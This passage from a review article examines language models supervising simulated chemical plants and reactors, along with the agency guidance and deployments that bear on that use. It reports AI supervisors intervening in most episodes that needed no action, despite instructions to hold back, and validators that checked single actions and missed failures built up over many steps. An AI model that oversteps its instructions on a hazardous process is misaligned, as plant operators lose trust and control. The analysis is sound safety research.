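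The model had been given both numbers from the start and could have found the gap with one subtraction. Alhazmi concludes that the content of the summary was the limiting factor, and more generally that the surrounding system makes a general model reliable, while the model itself is replaceable. This is probably right for these tests, but it weakens the case for paying for a more capable model.

### Reasoning effort and the three trips

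The best evidence for more reasoning comes from one episode of the hardest safety-gap scenario, in which the reactant imbalance begins during high production. Alhazmi ran Sonnet-5 on this episode at both levels of effort, with the same noise seed.

At low effort, the model diagnosed a sticking valve. It switched on the override loops and made a series of setpoint corrections, none of which addressed the imbalance. Liquid built up in the stripper until a high-level interlock tripped the plant at 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model identified the imbalance and switched on the composition trims. Because the trims temporarily disturb the vessel levels, the model also cut production in stages. The plant ran for the full 48 hours.

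The validator accepted every action in both runs. It could check whether an action was permitted and looked safe in the nominal simulation, but not whether the diagnosis behind it was right.

The case shows how extra reasoning could plausibly prevent a trip, but it is a single pair of runs. A language model's answers vary from run to run, and Alhazmi did not repeat either run, so chance could explain the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also got through this episode, at about a twentieth of the cost per episode of Sonnet-5 at low effort. Alhazmi does not estimate the size of the effect of reasoning effort in general.

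GLM-5.2 caused the other two trips in the 156 episodes that language models supervised. In one, the feed composition was varying at random and the plant would have kept running without intervention. Reactor pressure was normal and nothing was approaching a limit, but the model diagnosed a compound fault. It switched on the override loops and the trims, cut production and moved several setpoints. The stripper drained to its low-level interlock at 16.5 hours. In the other episode, the model correctly diagnosed a composition fault and switched on the trims, but then wrongly changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed. The corrections it made for the lost feed overfilled the stripper.

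Both failures built up through several actions that were each acceptable on their own. The validator checked each action separately, using a simulation that did not include the real disturbance, so it was unlikely to catch either failure. Alhazmi proposes checking the whole episode instead.

Across the four configurations, the model acted in 42 of the 60 episodes (70%) that required no action, despite the instruction to show restraint. Only one of the 42 ended in a trip. The other 41 count as successes in a simulation, but in a control room operators would have to notice and understand each change to a healthy plant, and they might reasonably stop trusting a supervisor that intervened unnecessarily this often.

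### A rule table with the same safety record

Alhazmi also tested a supervisor that used a fixed rule table instead of a language model. The rules were written from general alarm-response practice before the main tests and were not adjusted to individual scenarios. The supervisor cut production when pressure became critical, switched on the trims and overrides when alarms persisted, and adjusted the relevant setpoint when a level alarm sounded. It used the same summary, action interface and validator as the models and kept the plant within its limits as well as they did.

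The most serious limit on the study's claim is that a few rules can solve the safety-gap scenarios by switching on equipment that the baseline leaves off. By the test that Vyas and colleagues set, a plant with only these faults should use the rules. Alhazmi acknowledges that engineers had already prepared a suitable component or procedure for every abnormal situation in the benchmark. The study therefore does not test situations without a prepared response, which are the main reason for wanting a language model.

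Alhazmi argues that the model understood the faults. Sonnet-5 at high effort identified the cause in all 15 safety-gap episodes, while the rule table did so in 2. A correct diagnosis helps a plant because it tells the maintenance crew what to repair. The comparison favors the model, though, because the rules respond to alarm thresholds rather than diagnosing faults. Conventional fault-diagnosis software would have been a fairer baseline.

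The scoring was also generous. The model could be called up to 12 times in an episode, each scenario had one or two correct answers on a list of twelve, and a single match was enough to count as correct. Accuracy was consistently lower when Alhazmi counted only the final diagnosis. An operator who received several different diagnoses during a fault would not know which one to act on. Better diagnosis also did not bring a better safety record in these tests, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest accuracy of the four configurations but no trips.

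Alhazmi also reran Sonnet-5 at high effort without the validator's forward simulation, and then with no validator at all. The plant stayed within its limits in all 39 episodes both times. In the original runs, the forward simulation had never blocked an action, and the static checks had rejected only three proposals, all at or just beyond a limit. Alhazmi takes this as evidence that the good decisions came from the model rather than the validator, and that language models are not too erratic to work above a safety-critical loop.

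That conclusion is reasonable for this model, but it doesn't extend to a model acting without restrictions, because the action interface stayed in place and the model could still consult the forward simulation itself. Alhazmi did not repeat the test with the cheaper models, which needed more correction. The static checks rejected 13 proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, or about one for every five or six actions they accepted, compared with one for every 33 from Sonnet-5 at high effort. GLM-5.2 had 27 rejections, the most of any configuration.

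Schall (2026) found unsafe proposals to be much more frequent than Alhazmi did. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* tested language models on five simulated scenarios, three of them derived from the Tennessee Eastman process, and reports unsafe proposals in 10 to 70% of runs. Schall's design confines the model to observing the plant and leaves safety-critical decisions to conventional software. The two studies define an unsafe proposal differently, and Alhazmi's interface prevents the model from expressing many bad actions. These differences may explain part of the gap.

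Alhazmi acknowledges the remaining limits. The study covers one process, and its claim that the method transfers to another plant with only a new process description is untested. Everything took place in simulation, and no published study has measured how much performance a language model of this kind would lose on a real plant. The study did not compare the model with human operators, whose job it is meant to do. The paper does not claim a safety integrity level.

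### What the results imply about size

DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the plant within its limits as often as Sonnet-5 at high effort, for about one thirty-third of the price. Readers could take this as support for small models, but V4-Flash is cheap without being small. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, it has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token, which helps to explain the price. At 4 bits per parameter, the memory it needs is

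284 billion × 0.5 bytes = 142 GB.

GLM-5.2 is larger still. Its developer, Z.ai, lists 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them used per token, in the software repository *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. SemiAnalysis reports a count of 753 billion from the released files. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would need about 372 GB by Z.ai's count. A plant could not install Sonnet-5 because Anthropic has not released its parameters.

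A plant with enough money could run V4-Flash on site. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running it on a single server with eight processor units of about 64 GB each and another terabyte of ordinary memory. The server produced about 89 tokens a second for one user, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 11 seconds, plus the time to read the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model on the compact Orin computer needed 102 seconds for a brief prompt and the same amount of reasoning. A large local model on powerful hardware can therefore be faster than a small one on a modest computer. However, V4-Flash is still a large model by any of the usual definitions, and the server would not fit in a cabinet beside the reactor.

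The study therefore does not show how a model that does fit there would perform. The smallest model tested has 28 times the usual 10-billion-parameter limit for a small model. A small model might also keep this plant within its limits, since the rule table did so without a language model. But that result would mostly reflect how easy the benchmark is, and would be little evidence of how the model would handle faults that nobody had prepared for.

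Vyas and Mercangöz put small models in charge of a similar task in the simulated acetone plant that contains the example vessel. Without a supervisor, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With a validator in place, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and the hosted GPT-5 nano each cut that number to between 5 and 8. In four of the scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, no single action they examined would have prevented a stop. These figures cannot be compared with Alhazmi's because the plants, faults and permitted actions differ. Neither study tested both an 8-billion-parameter model and a model the size of GLM-5.2 on the same faults.

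## The case for keeping language models out of safety decisions

Whether a model is small or large matters less if neither kind is dependable enough to make safety decisions. In joint guidance of 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies, including the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

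The agencies' definition of a large language model covers any advanced model that takes a request in ordinary language and generates a reply. It sets no minimum size, so the advice applies equally to an 8-billion-parameter model in a cabinet beside the reactor. However, the advice is a judgement made in one sentence, in one row of a table of risks, and the agencies cite no tests of language models in plants to support it. The guidance is also voluntary.

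### The agencies' reasons

The main reason to keep language models out of safety decisions is that they hallucinate, producing plausible but false statements. An operator who asks why the pressure is rising in the example vessel might get a confident account of a heater fault when the actual cause is a stuck vent valve. An invented cause can be harder to catch than a broken sensor because it can fit every reading on the screen, while a broken sensor's reading will often conflict with another instrument.

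The agencies also warn of drift, where a model becomes less accurate because the plant no longer resembles its training data. If engineers replace the vent valve with a larger one, a model fine-tuned on the old valve's records will predict the wrong pressure response. Keeping one version of the model on a local server does not prevent this, because the plant still changes. A general model that is given a description of the plant with every request is probably less prone to drift, provided somebody keeps the description up to date.

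When a model makes a mistake, engineers may struggle to find out why, which slows recovery and complicates audits. A reasoning model writes out its steps, but an auditor would still have to establish that those steps led to the answer. Researchers are developing tools to explain models' decisions, but the agencies consider it an open question whether these would be adequate for OT.

False alarms add to the operator's workload and can cause unnecessary shutdowns. The agencies advise plants to compare a system's false positives with how often it detects real faults. Suppose a model checks the vessel every hour and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of checks (an invented figure). It would raise about 88 false alarms a year. If the vessel also had four real faults that year and the model caught them all, only one alarm in 23 would be genuine, and operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

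Finally, adding AI makes the system more complex and creates new ways for it to fail. The vessel's operators would need a procedure for when the model's output is late, unreadable or inconsistent with the control-room display.

### Predictive models at levels 0 to 3

The agencies accept other kinds of AI much closer to the process. In their version of the Purdue model, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. A predictive model takes measurements and returns a number or a category, such as the probability that a valve is sticking. Some modern level 1 controllers run small predictive models to detect anomalies. On the example vessel, such a model could compare the vent's commanded opening with the flow of hydrogen and raise an alarm when they stop matching. At level 4, a language model might summarise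 a year of those alarms for the maintenance planners.

This describes common practice and does not prohibit anything. Most of the agencies' reasons also apply to predictive models, which drift, raise false alarms and can be hard to explain. The clearest difference is that a predictive model's output is narrow, so engineers can count how often it was right. That difference shrinks when an action interface narrows a language model's output to a short list of choices.

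### Conditions for AI in control

Where AI acts on the process, the agencies want operators to limit how much it does without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. But approval takes time. In the earlier example of the stuck vent, the supervisor had 7 minutes to act and the 8-billion-parameter model took 102 seconds to answer. This leaves a little over five minutes for an operator to read, check and approve the proposal, which is feasible for a single fault but tight when several alarms sound at once.

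The plant must also be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation, and operators should set the thresholds for switching. The vessel's PI loop could return to a setpoint engineers chose in advance, since the model's last setpoint might be the problem. Manual operation only works as a fallback if people can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that reliance on AI erodes that skill.

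They also prefer designs in which the control system sends copies of its measurements out of the OT network to an intermediate store, where the model reads them. An attacker who takes over the model then has no standing connection into the plant. However, a strictly one-way link cannot carry setpoint changes back, so either a person enters them or engineers build a return path, which brings back some of the exposure the design was meant to avoid.

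Before any of this, the agencies advise owners to consider whether an established technology would meet the need, much as Vyas and colleagues do.

### Supplements in 2026

The December 2025 text still appears to be current. The copy of the CISA guidance on the Australian government's cyber security website has the same sentence about safety decisions. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, a news report from autumn 2026, refers to the guidance without mentioning a later edition.

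The most relevant supplement is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published in May with CISA, the NSA and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document covers AI agents in IT systems and refers readers to the December guidance for governance in OT. Its advice is stricter. Organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and require human approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on low-risk tasks and human review in August, after an incident involving an AI agent.

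Later guidance from CISA and four allied agencies considers model size, but for reasons of cost and continuity. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*, the agencies suggest smaller or locally run models for simpler tasks, and manual fallbacks at critical infrastructure in case AI becomes unavailable. NIST has started its own guidance, and *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a profile of NIST's AI risk framework for critical infrastructure, including OT.

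### The assistant at two gas-fired power plants

The GE Vernova assistant is a working example of a language model that makes no control decisions. Fu and Gabriel arrived at its design after two prototypes that gave AI models more of the work.

A gas turbine's control logic is a large network of function blocks, such as logic gates, timers and comparators, joined by signals. After a trip, an engineer traces backwards from the protection signal to find the conditions that could have produced it, which can take hours. A language model assisting the engineer needs an accurate map of the network.

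The first prototype drew the map from a 6,979-page PDF printout that engineers routinely exchange. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, read each page and listed the blocks, signals and connections. The model was a version of Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters, and it needed 3.1 hours on four data-centre graphics processors. Its connection precision was 0.51, where

precision = correct connections reported ÷ all connections reported.

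Almost half the connections the model reported were wrong, and Fu and Gabriel could not measure how many real connections it missed. The model recognised the blocks themselves with a precision of 0.97, and individual pages looked plausible enough to encourage the team to continue. It copied 75% of the blocks' equations correctly on a sample of 100 pages, but only 36% over the whole document.

Much of the problem lay in the printout, so a better model would not have solved it. About 65% of the pages contained no diagram, yet the model extracted components from them. Printed labels did not always match the controller's internal names, and a model reading one page at a time could not follow connections onto the next. The later stages of the software did not check the map, so its errors carried over into every explanation.

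The team then learned from controls engineers that GE Vernova's engineering tool could export the network as a structured table. Ordinary software converted the 168,220 rows for one turbine controller into a graph in under 10 seconds. The full graph for one plant, with seven controllers and about 221,000 nodes, took under 30 seconds on a laptop. Fu and Gabriel conclude that a team should look for the original source of its data before choosing a model.

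In the second prototype, a language model worked as an agent and chose its own searches of the graph. Besides being slow, it was inconsistent. Fu and Gabriel asked it 40 questions, three times each, and measured the overlap between runs as

overlap = nodes retrieved in both runs ÷ nodes retrieved in either run.

The average overlap was 0.61. The agent made between 0 and 31 database calls per question and occasionally answered without looking anything up. With fixed searches, the overlap was 1.0 and the average correctness score rose from 85% to 94%. Another language model assigned the scores, and no human independently reviewed them, so they are more useful for comparing the two designs than for estimating accuracy in the field.

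The installed system divides the work as follows.

| Step | Performed by | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | Phrase rules, or the language model if they find no match | The model can choose only one of eight searches or "unsupported" |
| Identify the component | Conventional software | The user chooses when a name has several matches |
| Retrieve the evidence | Conventional software | Fixed searches have limits on depth and size |
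| Explain the result | Language model | The user can inspect the retrieved graph, which the model cannot alter |

Fu and Gabriel replayed a trip from October 2025 at a unit that now has the assistant. The trip signal indicated that a compressor bleed valve was not in its commanded position. Software traced the signal back to a block with the equation

(A + D) × not B × C

where + means "or" and × means "and". A is true when the valve's position deviates from the command, D keeps the alarm on once it has started, and B and C are two other plant conditions. The trace showed what could have caused the trip but not what did. For that, a separate tool checked the plant's stored measurements. The command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97, so the valve had not moved.

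This is one replay of a past event, and the system has been tested on only one manufacturer's control format. The model's explanations can still contain errors, but an engineer can check them against the graph, and they do not control any valves. The design also does not require a particularly large model. The installed model has 35 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the model that misread the printout.

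Fu and Gabriel limit their rule to operations that engineers can list in advance, and consider agents appropriate for open-ended work. Supporters of larger models can accept that rule, because they care about abnormal situations that nobody has listed. The deployment shows that a language model can be useful without making decisions, but it does not test whether one could make them well.

### Safety decisions and supervisory decisions

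Those who would delegate more to language models can reply that the agencies' warning covers only safety decisions. In the narrow sense, a safety decision determines whether protective equipment acts, such as whether to open the blowdown valve at 4.00 bar. A supervisory decision changes a setpoint, mode or procedure while that equipment remains available. They can argue that a model that lowers the reactor temperature at 3.4 bar is making a supervisory decision, which the warning does not cover, as long as the safety instrumented system stays independent and intact.

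The text gives this reading some support. CISA and its partners state that "safety" on its own always means functional safety, a term engineers mostly use for protective functions. They also advise caution with AI that directly influences control, which would be unnecessary if they considered every control action a safety decision. Marcus Fowler, chief executive of Darktrace Federal, likewise told SC Media that the guidance encourages caution around "LLM-first approaches" to safety decisions (*CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*). Darktrace sells security software and contributed to the guidance.

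But the agencies describe functional safety as physical safety in general, covering harm to people and property, not just the safety instrumented system. In the same table row as the warning, they also say that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. They do not define "critical", but deciding how to respond to rising pressure in a hydrogen vessel would surely qualify.

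There is an engineering problem with the narrow reading too. Protective equipment sometimes fails when the plant needs it, so

dangerous events per year = demands on the protection per year × probability that it fails on demand.

Suppose the protection fails once in 100 demands. With one demand every ten years, a dangerous event would occur about once in 1,000 years. With the same protective equipment, a poor supervisor that caused a demand every year would raise that to about once in 100 years. A good supervisor would reduce the number of demands, as the language models did in Alhazmi's simulation. Supervisory decisions therefore affect safety, and they matter even more when a fault has already weakened the protection. With the vent stuck at 20%, for example, the protective system has to rely more on the blowdown valve.

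A single action interface can also allow both kinds of decision. Alhazmi's models could change a setpoint or order a shutdown. Choosing to keep a plant running as it approaches a limit is a safety decision in any ordinary sense, even if independent safety equipment would eventually be triggered.

The guidance therefore allows for a supervisory model that the plant can switch off and whose proposals a person approves. It gives little support to a model that acts alone on a hazardous process, as the models did in the simulations by Alhazmi and by Vyas and Mercangöz. The agencies do not forbid such use, but they advise operators to limit it. Their May 2026 advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks would be a further reason to avoid it, although they wrote that advice for IT systems.

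## Whether narrow training can replace size: a reactor control study

Belcak and colleagues expect a small model fine-tuned for one job to do that job well enough. Lee, Roy and colleagues (December 2025, later revised) tested a version of this idea on a simulated nuclear reactor in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*. They trained a language model with 360 million parameters to write commands for the control rods. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 0.72 GB, less than a twentieth of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs. They argue that compact models trained on one domain are a better route to controlling physical systems than ever-larger general models.

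### One target, many correct commands

Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core slows the chain reaction and lowers the power, and pulling them out raises it. Operators move the rods in groups called banks. The simulated reactor has two banks, each with a position between 0 and 180 steps. In the main tests, every run starts at the same power, defined as 1.0, with bank 1 fully withdrawn at 180 and bank 2 partly inserted at 100.

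The model receives the starting power and a target power and outputs six numbers: a position, a start time and a speed for each bank. KOMODO, an open-source reactor simulator, then carries out the command and calculates the power at a fixed later time. The model issues only one command and receives no feedback during the simulation.

Many commands lead to the same power. Either bank 1 or bank 2 can move alone, or both can move together or in turn, and the timing and speed can vary. Similarly, in the example vessel, a wider vent opening and a lower temperature can both reduce the pressure.

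Copying a reference command is therefore a poor training target. The usual measure of a copy is

copying error = sum of (model's number − reference number)² over the six numbers.

If the reference inserts bank 2 and the model gets the same result by inserting bank 1, the copying error is large even though the reactor ends up where it should. A command can also be within a few steps of the reference and still miss the target, because bank 2 starts in the region where each step changes the power most.

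Lee and colleagues instead judge a command by its outcome:

power error = |power reached − target power| ÷ target power.

A command succeeds if this error is within a chosen tolerance, usually 5%. For commands that moved only bank 1, the model's bank 1 position differed from the reference by about 26 steps on average after training on 1,000 examples and by about 27 after training on 100,000. Yet its success in the simulator improved greatly over the same range.

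### Two phases of training

Lee and colleagues started with SmolLM2, an openly available small language model. In the first phase, they trained it on the six-number commands alone, and it learned what a valid command looks like. In the second phase, they added the starting and target powers and trained a small set of extra parameters to connect a target with a command. They used sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated examples. About 30% of the examples moved only bank 1, 30% moved only bank 2, 30% moved both at once and 10% moved one after the other. Training on the largest set took six hours on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

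A version that skipped the first phase succeeded in 0.3% of runs. Lee and colleagues conclude that both phases are necessary, but that version also had less training overall, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the order of the phases from the benefit of more training.

The outcome scoring came after training, so KOMODO's results for the model's own attempts never changed its parameters. In both phases, the model learned to predict the next token of stored commands. Outcomes affected training only through the choice of examples, which were commands that had worked, so the model was still learning by imitation, although the paper describes outcomes as a learning signal. Next-token prediction suits the problem better than the copying error above because a language model can give several commands a high probability, whereas a model trained on squared error is pulled towards their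 average.

### Results from 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Lee and colleagues tested each version on 2,000 new runs in the simulator.

| Training examples | Within 1% of target | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

The average error fell from 10.05% to 0.61%. The paper also reports that the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, fell about 500-fold, from 250 to 0.5 squared percentage points. Its other figures imply a somewhat smaller but still large drop. With the largest training set, 53 runs missed by more than 5%, and the worst 1% of runs missed by at least 7.22%. Those runs alone bring the variance to about 0.75, so it fell at most about 330-fold. They also contradict the paper's statement that the worst error was under 2%.

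Errors above 10% disappeared in the 2,000 sampled runs, but they could still occur in other runs. By a standard rule of thumb, an event that never occurs in n independent trials could still have a true rate as high as 3 ÷ n. For 2,000 runs, that is 0.15%, or about one command in 670.

### What the misses mean

About 160 of the 2,000 runs (8%) missed the 1% tolerance. If the target is 80% of the starting power, a run misses if it ends below 79.2% or above 80.8%. An error that small is not dangerous in itself, and ordinary feedback control would normally remove it. About two-thirds of these 160 runs were still within 5% of the target.

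The other 53 are more worrying. They all came from requests to change the power by less than 10%, where the success rate at the 5% tolerance was 86%, compared with 100% for larger changes. An error of 5% is roughly half or more of such a small change. For any request smaller than about 5%, leaving the rods alone would have met the tolerance, so in some of these runs the command may have been worse than no command. If operators requested one small adjustment a day (a hypothetical rate), there would be about 51 such misses a year unless something else caught them.

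### The preference for one bank

The model moved only bank 2 in 76% of its commands, compared with 30% of the training examples. It moved a single bank, either 1 or 2, in 96% of its commands. Lee and colleagues see this as evidence that the model had found the most reliable strategy and was no longer imitating its data. The strategy makes physical sense, and they note that human operators also prefer the bank in the most responsive position.

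Their own results make this interpretation doubtful. The version trained on 1,000 examples already used bank 2 alone in 78% of runs, although fewer than half of those commands worked. The preference did not grow as the commands became more reliable.

The way commands are written may explain it better. Each command begins with bank 1's position, which is presumably always 180 in examples that move only bank 2 but takes many different values in the others. That would make 180 the most probable first number, so a model that tends to write the most probable number would usually leave bank 1 where it is, whether or not that was the best choice.

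The version trained on the largest set moved both banks at once in 75 runs and succeeded in only 23, so these runs account for 52 of the 53 misses. Lee and colleagues suggest that it used this difficult manoeuvre only when a single bank could not handle the change. But every miss occurred on a small power change, so most of these two-bank commands must have been for small changes, where one bank should have been enough.

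### Other starting positions and a second simulator

Lee and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the fixed starting position by training another version on 50,000 examples from the usual start and 50,000 with the two banks' positions swapped.

| Start | Within 1% | Within 5% | Within 10% | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 67.3% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 10.5% |
| Swapped | 58.4% | 90.3% | 98.2% | 21.2% |

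Errors above 10% returned in both cases, and from the swapped start they affected about 36 of 2,000 runs. The model used bank 1 alone more often when that bank was in the responsive position (41% of runs, up from 18%), so the starting position affected its choice, but bank 2 alone was still the most common choice. A real reactor has far more than two possible starting states, and this result suggests that each additional state reduces precision somewhat unless the training set also grows.

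The second simulator, PyRK, treats the whole reactor as a single point, and its commands have two numbers instead of six. More than 94% of commands came within 1% of the target. Lee and colleagues call this transfer, but they first repeated both training phases on 10,000 PyRK examples. The method also worked on PyRK, but the study doesn't show that anything the model had learned from KOMODO helped. PyRK was also an easier test. All its training commands lowered the power, and with the same number of KOMODO examples, only 26.2% of commands had come within 1% of the target.

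Every test consisted of a single step under normal conditions. No sensor gave a false reading, no rod stuck, and no command depended on the result of an earlier one. The model also gives no estimate of its uncertainty, so an operator could not tell one of the 53 bad commands from the other 1,947. Lee and colleagues claim reliability on the sampled cases, not safety in a real plant, and think the most defensible near-term use is to have the model suggest commands that a simulator and an operator then check.

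### The missing comparisons

Lee and colleagues varied the amount of training data but kept the model's size fixed, and they did not run a large model on the same task. The study therefore can't show that narrow training replaces size. A larger model fine-tuned on the same 100,000 examples might or might not have done better.

Lee and colleagues compared the model with two simple formulas. The first multiplied the requested power change by a fixed gain to get a rod movement, and succeeded in 40.7% of runs at the 5% tolerance. The second chose among six gains according to the size and direction of the change, and succeeded in 75.8%, with most of its failures on large power reductions. They call both formulas PID controllers (a PID controller is a PI controller with a third term that responds to the rate of change). Unlike the example vessel's PI loop, however, neither formula uses feedback,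 because KOMODO accepts only one command per run. They acknowledge that modern conventional controllers would do better than these formulas, and say that a comparison with model predictive control is under way.

A lookup table would have been a useful baseline. In the main test, the starting power and rod positions never change, so the target power is the only input that varies. Software could store the training examples, find the one whose power is closest to the target and repeat its command. If 1,000 examples were spread evenly between half and one and a half times the starting power, neighbouring entries would be 0.1% of the starting power apart. KOMODO always gives the same result for the same command, so nearly all the repeated commands should land within 1% of the target. With that many examples, 6% of the language model's commands did. Nobody has published this test, and the real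 examples are probably spread less evenly, but the task does not seem to need a language model of any size.

Alhazmi's benchmark had a similar weakness, since a short table of rules kept its plant within limits just as well as the language models did. The reactor study is good evidence that narrow training can make a very small model precise on a fixed, well-sampled task. It has little bearing on abnormal situations, where supporters of larger models expect size to matter.

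### The evidence against general models

Lee and colleagues also argue that general models are poorly suited to control, because the best of them reach "only 50–53% accuracy on basic quantitative physics tasks". The figure comes from *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), a test of models that accept video as well as text. A model watches a clip of two or three seconds, receives one real measurement, such as the diameter of a billiard ball, and has to estimate another quantity, such as the ball's speed.

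The score is not the percentage of correct answers. For each question, it is

score = number of tolerances the answer meets ÷ 10,

where the ten tolerances run from 90% down to 10% in equal steps, followed by 5%. If the true speed is 10 metres per second and the model answers 12.5, the error is 25%. The answer meets seven of the ten tolerances and scores 70%. A model that was wrong by 45% on every question would score 50%. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 53.1, while human volunteers, who had to judge by eye, averaged 55.6.

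This is weak evidence about reactor control, because a plant's instruments supply its measurements as numbers and no controller has to estimate them from a video. The 360-million-parameter model cannot process video. Larger models also score higher on the benchmark, at least within a family. Versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 29.0, 38.8 and 46.0.

In a more relevant test from the same benchmark, Li and colleagues multiplied the supplied measurement by factors between 0.001 and 700. The correct answer changed in proportion, but the models' answers tended to stay near everyday values. On these questions, GPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1 to 15.4. *AI Can't Do Physics Well and That's a Roadblock to Autonomy*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a model that was told a car was 6,000 metres long and then had to estimate its width. A model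 with this tendency that supervised a plant could discount an unusual reading exactly when the reading mattered.

Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, later asked two models how an outcome would change if one property of a simulated scene changed. When the question supplied all the numbers and asked only for a ratio, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL matched the physical law on 86% and 84% of the items where the outcome should change. They usually failed when they had to measure the scene from video and answer in metres. The models seem to have known the physics but not applied it to what they saw, so their video scores are a poor guide to how they would reason about numbers from a plant.

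Newer models have not clearly overtaken the 53% figure, but few of them have published scores. The leaderboard in *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) still ranks GPT-5.1 first and lists no model released in 2026. A competition on the benchmark has named its winners, but its website (QuantiPhy, 2026) does not give their scores. Tan and colleagues tested eight models on a smaller set of 159 questions, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 52.6. None of the eight was among the strongest models of 2026.

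The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.1 fell from 53.1 to 42.0 in the later test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 22.8 to 50.2. When the scores of unchanged models shift this much, a difference of a few points between an old model and a new one means very little.

Tan and colleagues also provide some support for narrow training. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to scale its answers with the measurement supplied. The training took 32 minutes on a laptop's graphics card. Before it, multiplying the measurement by 20 left the model's answer to one question almost unchanged. Afterwards, the model's answers followed the measurement closely on new simulated videos, and its accuracy on *QuantiPhy* improved across a range of scales. The training corrected one well-defined error, for which a simple rule gives the right answer at any scale. Engineers have no such rule for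 generating the right response to a fault that nobody anticipated.

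## How small and large models compare as general agents

The reactor study could not show whether model size matters, because Lee and colleagues trained models of only one size. A fair test gives small and large general-purpose models the same tasks, tools and prompts. Several studies of software agents come close to this, though most involve computers rather than machinery.

### Diagnosing faults in IT systems

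The closest counterpart to plant fault diagnosis comes from IT operations. In *Agentic Performance at the Edge*, Wang and Woisetschläger (2026) tested open models from the Qwen, Phi and Mistral families on 60 problems from the ITBench benchmark. In 25 of them, the model had to find which cloud service had caused an unexpected cost. In the other 35, which concerned site reliability, it had to trace an incident in a distributed system to its root cause.

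Every model had the same tools, which could search logs and alerts, look up how components were connected, rank possible causes and break down a cost. A model could make one tool call at a time and take at most 12 steps. ITBench's software then compared its answer with the known cause. Each model attempted the full set three times with different random seeds.

Three Qwen models specialised for programming, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, tied for the best average score at 33.9%. The smallest took 1.45 seconds per task and the largest 6.22. Generation mattered more than size in at least one case, where two Phi models, both with 3.8 billion parameters, scored close to 0% and 28.6%. The type of task mattered even more. The best models in each family solved around 56 to 63% of the cost problems but only about 6 to 10% of the incidents.

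The equal Qwen scores are fairly weak evidence that a plant gains nothing by going beyond 7 billion parameters. Nearly every model failed nearly every incident, so the test can hardly rank them. With only 60 problems, a score of one third has a sampling error of about 6 percentage points, which could easily hide a real difference of several points. The study also included no large hosted model, and Wang and Woisetschläger note that the strongest results on the benchmark's public leaderboard typically come from much larger models.

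How a model fails matters to an operator as much as how often it fails. Wrong answers made up 89% of the Qwen models' failures on incidents, while 65% of the Phi models' failures involved both a tool error and running out of steps. A plant can detect that a model has run out of steps and switch to a fallback, but a wrong diagnosis looks just like a right one. The study reports these shares by model family, not size, so it doesn't show whether larger models make fewer tool errors.

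### Controlling devices in a home and an office

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison on physical equipment. The researchers ran nine models on the five kinds of request that a working home-automation system sends to a language model, using device lists from a real house and a real office. The local models all ran at 4 bits per parameter. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for three of the five kinds of request and for all 280 test cases.

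| Model | Device commands | Planning | Writing code | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 33.6 | 8.0 | 24.0 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 62.1 | 30.0 | 36.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 50.9 | 52.0 | 38.0 | 58.2 |
| Gemma4 E2B | 56.0 | 46.0 | 34.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemma4 E4B | 81.9 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 78.6 |
| Gemma4 12B | 95.7 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 88.2 |
| Gemma4 26B | 94.8 | 88.0 | 80.0 | 90.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | 93.1 | 82.0 | 94.0 | 89.6 |
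| Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) | 99.1 | 84.0 | 100.0 | 95.4 |

Within each family, the overall score rises with model size, most steeply below 12 billion parameters. Above that size, the local models score close to the hosted ones except at writing code.

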